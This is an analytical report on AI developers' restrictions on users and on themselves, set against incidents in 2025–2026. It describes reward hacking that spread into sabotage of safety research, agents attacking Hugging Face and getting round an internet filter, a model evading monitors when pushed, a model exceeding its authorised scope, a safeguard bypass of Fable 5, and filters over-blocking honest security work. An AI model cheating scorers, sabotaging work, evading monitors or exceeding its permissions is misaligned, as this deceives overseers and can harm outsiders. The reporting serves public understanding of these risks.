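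In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether this kind of cheating spreads to other behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it became worse on tests of other conduct, reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with malicious people. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

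Whether the misalignment spreads seems to depend on what cheating implies about the model's character, much as insecure code had broad effects in the fine-tuning experiments only when the assistant was deceiving its user. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated in almost every case, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A developer could therefore reduce the damage by changing its own instructions. The study's main limitation is that it can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks where they would work.

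OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence from ordinary training. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that produced the models involved. In one of these runs, agents also probed their surroundings more, and their unauthorised messages to one another became more serious. Faults in OpenAI's own systems made some tasks impossible to complete honestly, so models could earn a reward on them only by breaking the rules.

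The OpenAI models aimed their deception almost entirely at the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers, so the findings don't show that the models had become hostile in general. The misalignment in OpenAI's records was narrower than the broad misalignment in Anthropic's experiment, but it arose by accident rather than under conditions that researchers had arranged. Outsiders haven't checked those records, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine that question after such incidents.

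Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, so users were at least one of several causes of that failure. In the case discussed here, by contrast, the rewards came from software that the developer had written.

### What rules for users could have prevented

All the incidents in the table could still have happened even if, throughout 2026, every customer had proved their identity, every company had kept every conversation, and nobody had evaded a ban. Preventing them would have taken things that rules for users don't affect: better-isolated test computers, clearer instructions to the agents, tasks that an honest agent could complete, and staff who stopped a test when an alarm went off.

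Defenders of such rules can reply that customers give agents far more tasks than testers do, so even a rare failure would happen often in public use. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If customers set a million tasks a day and agents failed at the same rate, there would be about 43 break-ins a day. The real rate should be much lower, since most customers have safeguards and don't ask for hacking. Developers also use agents heavily themselves, as OpenAI's review of billions of runs shows.

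The reply is stronger for businesses that build their own agents. They write their agents' instructions and may leave out the ones that made OpenAI's agents much safer. They may also give an agent access to email and payment systems and then stop checking its work, as the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apparently did. These businesses could unknowingly create some of the conditions of a badly run test.

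Defenders can also point out that developers' tests are meant to provoke failures. Testers choose hard tasks and remove safeguards to find out the worst a model can do, and then examine the records. Customers rarely examine theirs as thoroughly, so laboratories will be overrepresented among known incidents, which is a good reason not to treat the table as a fair sample. But testers are also supposed to contain any attack they provoke, and the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do that. The spreadsheet and Medicare tasks weren't meant to provoke failures.

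The most important reply is that malicious users have done more damage than developers. The Russian group that used Claude stole over 300,000 identity records from one government body, while the worst of Anthropic's own incidents exposed several hundred rows of data. If the worst failures are those that hurt the most people, users caused them, though deliberately rather than through carelessness. Rules for users might have prevented some of these failures.

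### Who is responsible

Peter Wildeford is right that "the AI itself was the attacker" at Hugging Face, but that doesn't settle who should be held responsible, since a model can't pay compensation or be disciplined. OpenAI had trained the model, set the task, built the test environment and received the warnings. Its responsibility grew over time, because in early May it could have called such behaviour a surprise, but by 27 June its own staff had connected the alarm to the test.

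AISI accepts a similar criticism. It writes that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it was too slow to revisit this judgement as models improved. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although Irregular had a part in the mistake. The makers of faulty software and the owners of poorly protected websites also contributed, but had much less control over what the agents did.

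Responsibility will be harder to assign when customers run agents this capable. A company might tell an agent to do whatever it takes to win a contract and give it the passwords to do so. If the agent then breaks into a competitor's computers, the company will deserve some of the blame, because it set the goal and granted the access. But the developer will still have to explain why its model treated that instruction as permission to commit a crime.

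## How the warnings become rules for users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems. If a company's agent broke into a competitor's computers, the company would have violated the policy even if nobody there had intended it, and Anthropic could close its account.

Developers restricted users well before they had any formal plan for catastrophic risk, and their reasons at the time were more ordinary.

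### Rules before thresholds

In 2021 developers needed OpenAI's approval to launch a public product on GPT-3, and OpenAI could attach conditions. That summer a newspaper story about a man who had used Project December to simulate his dead fiancée brought the service many new users. Its developer, Jason Rohrer, asked OpenAI for a larger quota to serve them. OpenAI's safety staff then looked at the service and demanded monitoring and limits. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI ended his access in September.

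According to him, OpenAI said it was worried about bad advice, suicide and voting, not superintelligence. He called the idea that one of his chatbots might escape "a laughable suggestion", and he was right about GPT-3, which could only send text back to his software.

OpenAI's terms would have required Rohrer to supervise his own customers. Developers still impose duties on businesses that offer their models to the public. For example, Anthropic requires any business that runs a consumer chatbot on Claude to tell people they are talking to an AI.

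A similar dispute arose that spring over the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Its maker, Latitude, used GPT-3 to continue whatever story a player typed, and OpenAI found that some players were writing sexual stories about children. Latitude introduced a filter in April 2021. The filter also caught innocent phrases, including one about an 8-year-old laptop, and players were angry to learn that staff might read private stories it had flagged. Hardly anyone defended the stories Latitude wanted to stop, but the filter took little account of context, and the company could correct the filter's mistakes only by reading more private text.

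In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, OpenAI gave its reasons for such controls, which it was adjusting to what it saw customers do. It had expected the main danger to be political disinformation, especially long misleading articles, so it limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once. The limit did little to reduce violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts spreading misleading material might be the greater risk. It also caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 in other ways, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

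### From a feared harm to a threshold

The safety frameworks that developers began to publish in 2023 depend much more on prediction. A company describes a harm it fears, names the level of ability a model would need to cause it (a capability threshold), tests new models for that ability and adds safeguards when a model has it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year.

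OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, the category that includes Rohrer's example of a chatbot telling people how to vote. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead rely on limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its guidelines for how models should behave. The framework now has two thresholds for the dangers it tracks. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

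Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a model with Critical capability, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how this worked for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for computer attacks. OpenAI feared that a malicious customer, or the model acting without permission, could break into well-defended systems on which many people depend. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

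- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many such systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100 per cent. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary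 user account full control of the machine.

These tests measure only ability. In the earlier formula for marginal risk, they help estimate q₁, an attacker's chance of success with the model, but not p, the share of users who would try. OpenAI also reported results for the version with fewer restrictions that it gives vetted defenders. Testing that version is a sensible way to look for danger, because safeguards can fail, but OpenAI still has to judge how many honest customers a safeguard should be allowed to inconvenience. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough.

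Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because models were reaching critical thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023.

Anthropic is now less firmly committed to stopping work when a threshold is crossed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and risk reports with external review. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts an objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company at the advocacy group Encode, that the February rewrite dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.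 Customers have no such discretion when the filter blocks their requests.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to meet it if it could help moderately well-funded teams with their own experts. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new wording appears harder for a model to meet. Biologists who use Claude encounter the filter under either wording. According to thezvi, Amodei counts this filtering among the decisions that have cost the company money.

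### A threshold that customers may never notice

Anthropic has another threshold for AI speeding up AI research, the process most likely to lead to superintelligence. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

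Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found a document for investors, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. That statement is compatible with the announcement, which was about where the research is heading rather than a single model.

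Outsiders have little evidence to go on. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to think it had not. Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't fully check a decision that depends on them.

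Zinner also writes that, at this threshold, the company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by its staff and its AI systems. It would also do ambitious security research, examine its models more thoroughly for misalignment, and try to become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Only the last measure is likely to affect customers, by making the existing filters harder to evade. The threshold most closely related to superintelligence therefore leads mainly to rules for Anthropic's own staff and AI systems.

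### The kinds of rule

Most of the rules that users do encounter are answers to deliberate misuse.

| Rule | What the user encounters | Main worry behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | A list of forbidden uses and required precautions | Misuse and careless reliance on a model |
| Review of applications | Questions about a project before access | Misuse through a product or research project |
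| Identity check | A request to prove who they are | Misuse by strangers and people already banned |
| Classifier | A blocked request or reply | Help with weapons or computer attacks |
| Monitoring | Usually nothing, unless something looks suspicious | Misuse spread over many requests, or an agent exceeding its task |
| Limits on fine-tuning | A rejected set of examples, or no fine-tuning at all | Lasting changes to a model's behaviour |
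| Regional ban | No service in some places | Use by hostile states |
| Account closure | Loss of access | Misuse that the company has detected |
| Tiered access | A restricted model, or a freer one after vetting | Dangerous skills that some professionals need |

A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether text is harmful. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for classifiers that would check both the user's request and Claude's reply. The reply classifier would update its estimate as Claude wrote, so it could intervene before the reply was complete. In slower monitoring afterwards, a model that is cheap to run would scan conversations and a more capable one would examine the suspicious ones. Staff would handle difficult cases and retrain the classifiers when someone found a new way round them. OpenAI also combines software with human review, according to its entry in OECD's *Pilot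 for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or close the account. Its policy bars banned users from returning through another account. OpenAI may close a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to a summary of its policy in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*. A company has to recognise banned users who return in order to keep them out, which is one reason for checking identities.

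Regional bans are cruder because they exclude people for where they are or who owns their company, regardless of what they want to ask. Amodei's list of costly decisions also includes refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic has a related ban on using Claude's answers to train another model without permission, which aims to prevent the copying that the company blames on Chinese laboratories.

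Limits on fine-tuning guard against the lasting changes described earlier, and they bind only customers who train a model through its developer.

The rules that best fit the phrase "careless users" are about trusting a model too much. If Claude recommends a medical treatment for a particular patient, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before the patient relies on it, and the patient must know that AI was involved. Similar rules cover legal advice, loans, hiring and other fields. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must limit the machine's speed or force. These precautions guard against errors such as a wrong dose or a badly aimed robot arm, and would be just as useful if no model ever became hostile.

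The rules aren't the same for everyone. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate.

### One request from a security tester

Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to look for weaknesses in its booking system. She thinks she has found one and asks a model to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates the flaw without doing damage. The hospital's engineers may want to see the exploit before they interrupt the service for repairs.

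Anthropic allows a security tester to use Claude to test a hospital's systems if the hospital has authorised the work. But Anthropic's classifier processes only what she types, so it can't confirm that she has a contract with the hospital and may block the reply. Anthropic states that a block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules, and she can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards.

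If she uses Astra instead, the model itself will probably refuse. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version doesn't write proof-of-concept exploits. When OpenAI tested Astra with forbidden requests designed to get round its safety training, it refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives no matching figure for how often the model refuses legitimate security work, but OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants.

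Rewording the request might make things worse for her. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, and it monitors those users across conversations. Someone who asks about break-ins all day could look like a criminal to such a system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the stricter treatment but doesn't explain how accounts are flagged.

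Her remaining option at OpenAI is Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders more access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have Astra's advanced abilities at first, so the programme was not yet open to her when OpenAI announced the plan in September. In the meantime she could do the work by hand or use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, whose safeguards don't block these tasks.

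A filter can't reliably tell an honest tester from a thief who types the same words, so under tiered access the company looks at who is asking. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants to its system by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. A tester with an employer and a client can show both fairly easily, but an amateur who looks for flaws in the evenings may find it much harder, even if she is just as honest and skilled.

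### When the model is the suspect

Even if OpenAI admits the tester to Daybreak Blue, it may interrupt her work. Software checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools, and stops actions that seem to exceed Astra's authority. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, she may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. If she reaches Astra through her own software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these interruptions can happen during long tasks and in work with no obvious connection to security.

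OpenAI had no such reason to interrupt people in 2021. It asked Rohrer to watch for chatbots that might harm the people talking to them. This monitor checks for an agent that might harm an outsider while its user has done nothing wrong. The difference comes from tools and from the events of the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

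That result suggests that training can do more than monitoring, and OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour by models. The company also has reason to worry about monitoring. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In most of these tests, someone had told the model to hide, so they don't show that it would do so by itself.

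Most remedies for misalignment don't apply to customers directly. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier models should now train without live internet access, and that it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways a model could escape. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November until January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Customers will notice these measures mainly as a longer wait for new models.

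### Keeping the assistant in character

Companies seldom restrict users in response to worries about a model's character. Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and character the model should have. A business can give Claude a different name and manner, but its values are supposed to stay the same, much as an actor's do during a play. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is meant to give users as much help and freedom as possible while limiting harm through sensible defaults. It ranks instructions so that a user can't override the company's most important rules by inventing a character.

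Training suits this problem better than a ban. In the Assistant Axis experiments, models drifted when simulated users were unhappy or were curious about machine consciousness. A company could not reasonably forbid either, but it can train a model not to drift in such conversations. This also protects people who would never read a usage policy.

Users may still ask for villains. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that Anthropic permits dark themes in creative work. Somebody who recreated C41N for a story would therefore probably break no rule. Anthropic's limits on role-play cover particular content, such as anything that sexualises children, and the use of a character to get forbidden help. A role-play in which an extremist explains how to make a weapon is forbidden because of the explanation.

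Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has also prohibited "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards its models. Ordinary frustration, criticism and testing remain allowed, though the company has not fully defined what counts as abuse. It will enforce the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, which some models have been able to do since August 2025. When Anthropic introduced that ability, it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status but wanted to take easy precautions in case it does. This is the company's most direct rule about how people treat a model, and it is based on the concern that users might harm Claude.

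## Whether the rules follow the danger

Critics charge that developers restrict their models for commercial reasons and use danger as the excuse. Sincere and cynical companies can announce a restriction in the same words, so it is more useful to look at how they act. If a restriction responds to a real danger, outsiders should be able to check the evidence for that danger, and the company should have to give something up to impose it. The company should loosen the restriction when the evidence weakens, and should apply it only to dangerous uses of the model.

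A restriction can lack any one of these marks for an innocent reason. Publishing the evidence may help attackers, and a rule written in a hurry may be clumsy. A restriction can also have a mark for reasons other than safety, since a company may accept a cost because it expects the publicity to be worth more. But a restriction with none of the four marks would be hard to explain as a safety measure.

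### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing. It showed samples of GPT-2's writing but did not estimate how much the model would add to what spammers could already do. OpenAI also admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold the full model. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among the announcement's authors.

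EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment of them. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, but not the academics who could have tested its claims. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. OpenAI had no such fix to wait for, because nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe well-written lies, and it had set no date for publication.

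In May OpenAI began to release larger versions in stages and to share the biggest ones with outside partners, who supplied some of the missing evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, a version half its size scored 6.72 and a version about a quarter of its size scored 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

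OpenAI published the full model in November, explaining that it was only slightly more convincing than the half-sized version, which was already public, and that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In effect, OpenAI was judging how much risk the release would add. Secrecy had also become less useful, because OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 independently, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model mainly slowed work on countermeasures, since such models were the best tools for identifying fake text.

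OpenAI therefore loosened the restriction as evidence came in, which counts against those who dismissed it as a publicity stunt. But outsiders had little evidence to check in February, and OpenAI gave up little money because it wasn't selling GPT-2. It also withheld the full model even from people who wanted to build detectors. The fear of spam was reasonable, since OpenAI later caught customers using GPT-3 for it, but the delay probably prevented little because so many replications were under way.

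### Mythos Preview and its successors, 2026

Anthropic offered much more evidence when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before criminals had similar tools.

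Outsiders could check some of this. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The programs' maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

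Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Each hash is a short string of characters computed from a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match would show that Anthropic had the description in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model found it unaided.

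AISI's tests on a simulated company network provided independent evidence. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model's performance was still improving, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. A criminal gang could easily afford 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for later use by Glasswing participants, depending on the split between input and output.

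The results also gave sceptics some support. Quinn stresses AISI's caveat about well-defended systems in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that the model completed more than 85 per cent of the apprentice-level exercises, but rival models already on sale did about as well. The case for withholding it therefore rested mainly on its ability to carry out long attacks. Simon Willison, a software developer with no access to the model, found the risks credible and called the delay "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

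Withholding the model also created a danger. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost every well-known piece of software. This gave thieves a stronger reason to steal the model's weights.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The free use probably costs Anthropic less than $100 million, because running a model should cost its developer less than customers pay, but Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else.

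Access to Mythos widened quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported on 2 June that about 200 groups now had it. A week later Anthropic released a new model under two names. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most work on computer security and some biology, while Mythos 5, for vetted partners, had fewer safeguards. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60 per cent less than the price of Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

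The evidence of danger had not weakened. In May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos and found it even more capable. But in April Anthropic had said it wanted to release models of this kind widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and in June it did roughly that. Commercial motives could also explain the timing, since the company had filed for its stock market listing eight days before it released Fable 5.

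The two names also let Anthropic restrict the model much more precisely. In April it had kept the model from novelists and accountants as well as from criminals. Fable 5 gave those harmless users nearly all of the model's abilities. According to teiss, if a student asked Fable 5 to find flaws in a piece of software, an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead.

### The government's order against Fable 5

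Two days after Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior American officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and did not explain the threat. That afternoon it sent an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

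Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The two sides disagree about why it did so.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, now accused it of taking a danger too lightly. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that Anthropic could hardly call the bypass trivial after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Nolan adds that, according to unnamed sources, officials suspected a China-linked group of using the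 same technique, but that the basis for this suspicion was unclear.

Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix any flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

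Later technical evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. Amazon's researchers had obtained several software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view when Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

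More than 40 security specialists, led by Facebook's former chief security officer Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The number of signatories soon passed 100, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that the best Chinese open models were only months behind, and that the order had taken a useful tool from defenders without reducing any real risk. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asks that any regulation rest on scientific tests, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and go no further than public safety requires. Many of the signatories use such models in their work, which gave them both an interest in the outcome and direct knowledge of what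 the models could do.

According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could demonstrate a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks. Neither Sacks's account nor the letter makes this distinction clear. If Stamos was right, Amazon had not unlocked the ability that had made Anthropic withhold Mythos.

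The order has few of the four marks. The government published no evidence, although it may have had secret intelligence. It cut off doctors, students and defenders to stop attackers, while weaker models that could produce the same result remained available. It did lift the controls after 18 days, and before that it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to show federal authorities new frontier models before release.

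To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company said the filter would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already found that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work available elsewhere, so although the change may have been politically necessary, it's hard to see what danger it reduced.

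Anthropic had helped create the standard that the government used against it. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release, and someone familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". This counts against the theory that Anthropic spread fear to get rules that suited it, since the first important rule shut down its best product and left its rivals' products on sale.

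What happened next fits that theory better. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common standard for judging bypasses. The draft rates a bypass on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. Such a standard might have prevented the June shutdown, but the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

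### OpenAI's limits on Astra

By June 2026, OpenAI was already vetting researchers for access to less restricted security models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In September, it decided to release Astra broadly but keep the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers, Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Five months earlier, Sam Altman had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over a similar decision.

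Altman might have changed his mind, or OpenAI might have copied marketing that worked. OpenAI had better reasons for caution by September than he had in April, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) links the company's caution to that attack and to Astra's considerable lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber tasks.

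In August, when OpenAI still could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, it also paused all work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the company slowed parts of the model's development and postponed its release. The delay suggests that OpenAI was not interested only in publicity, since it could have announced the danger without slowing its work.

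OpenAI had promised in August to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before release. But El Balad's *OpenAI تكشف تفاصيل Astra*, published after the September announcement, points out that outsiders had not yet confirmed the company's claims. OpenAI had not named the testers or explained how it would choose them, and it was unclear whether the American government was involved. Choosing the testers in private also gives OpenAI influence over which security firms have the best tools.

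The restriction on Astra was the best targeted of the four from the start. Ordinary customers could expect to use Astra for other work, whereas the restrictions of February 2019 and April 2026 denied the public any access to the full models.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Restrictions on developers themselves are a harder test of sincerity, because they can stop a company's most valuable work. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Amodei's argument that others would build the technology if careful companies stopped is a serious defence of the change, but the company removed its most demanding promise while, by its own account,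 its models were becoming more dangerous.

Later events count in the developers' favour. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced that month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

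OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Giving up a flagship product is costly, and the restriction falls on the developer whose model misbehaved rather than on customers who had done nothing wrong.

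These pauses followed incidents or alarming tests, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. They show that the companies will sometimes accept a setback once something has gone wrong. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to make it stop before anything had gone wrong. It also gave outsiders a commitment to hold the company to, which they lack when the company is free to decide either way.

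### What the restrictions cost users

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for how often its filters stop honest security work with these models. Anthropic concedes the number is not small. It set the filter on Fable 5 to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider than for any earlier model. According to the open letter, security specialists found the result funny on launch day.

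A wider safety margin can block many more honest questions while stopping few additional malicious ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 10,000 security questions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the malicious questions and 5 per cent of the honest ones blocks about 10 malicious questions and 500 honest ones a day. A filter with a wider margin, which stops 99.9 per cent of the malicious questions and 20 per cent of the honest ones, catches about one more malicious question every 11 days and blocks about 1,500 more honest ones every day.

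This trade-off could still be worthwhile if the extra malicious question would have led to an attack on a power grid, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model. Honest users also lose less when Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 than when no model answers, though a defender working on a difficult flaw may need the better model.

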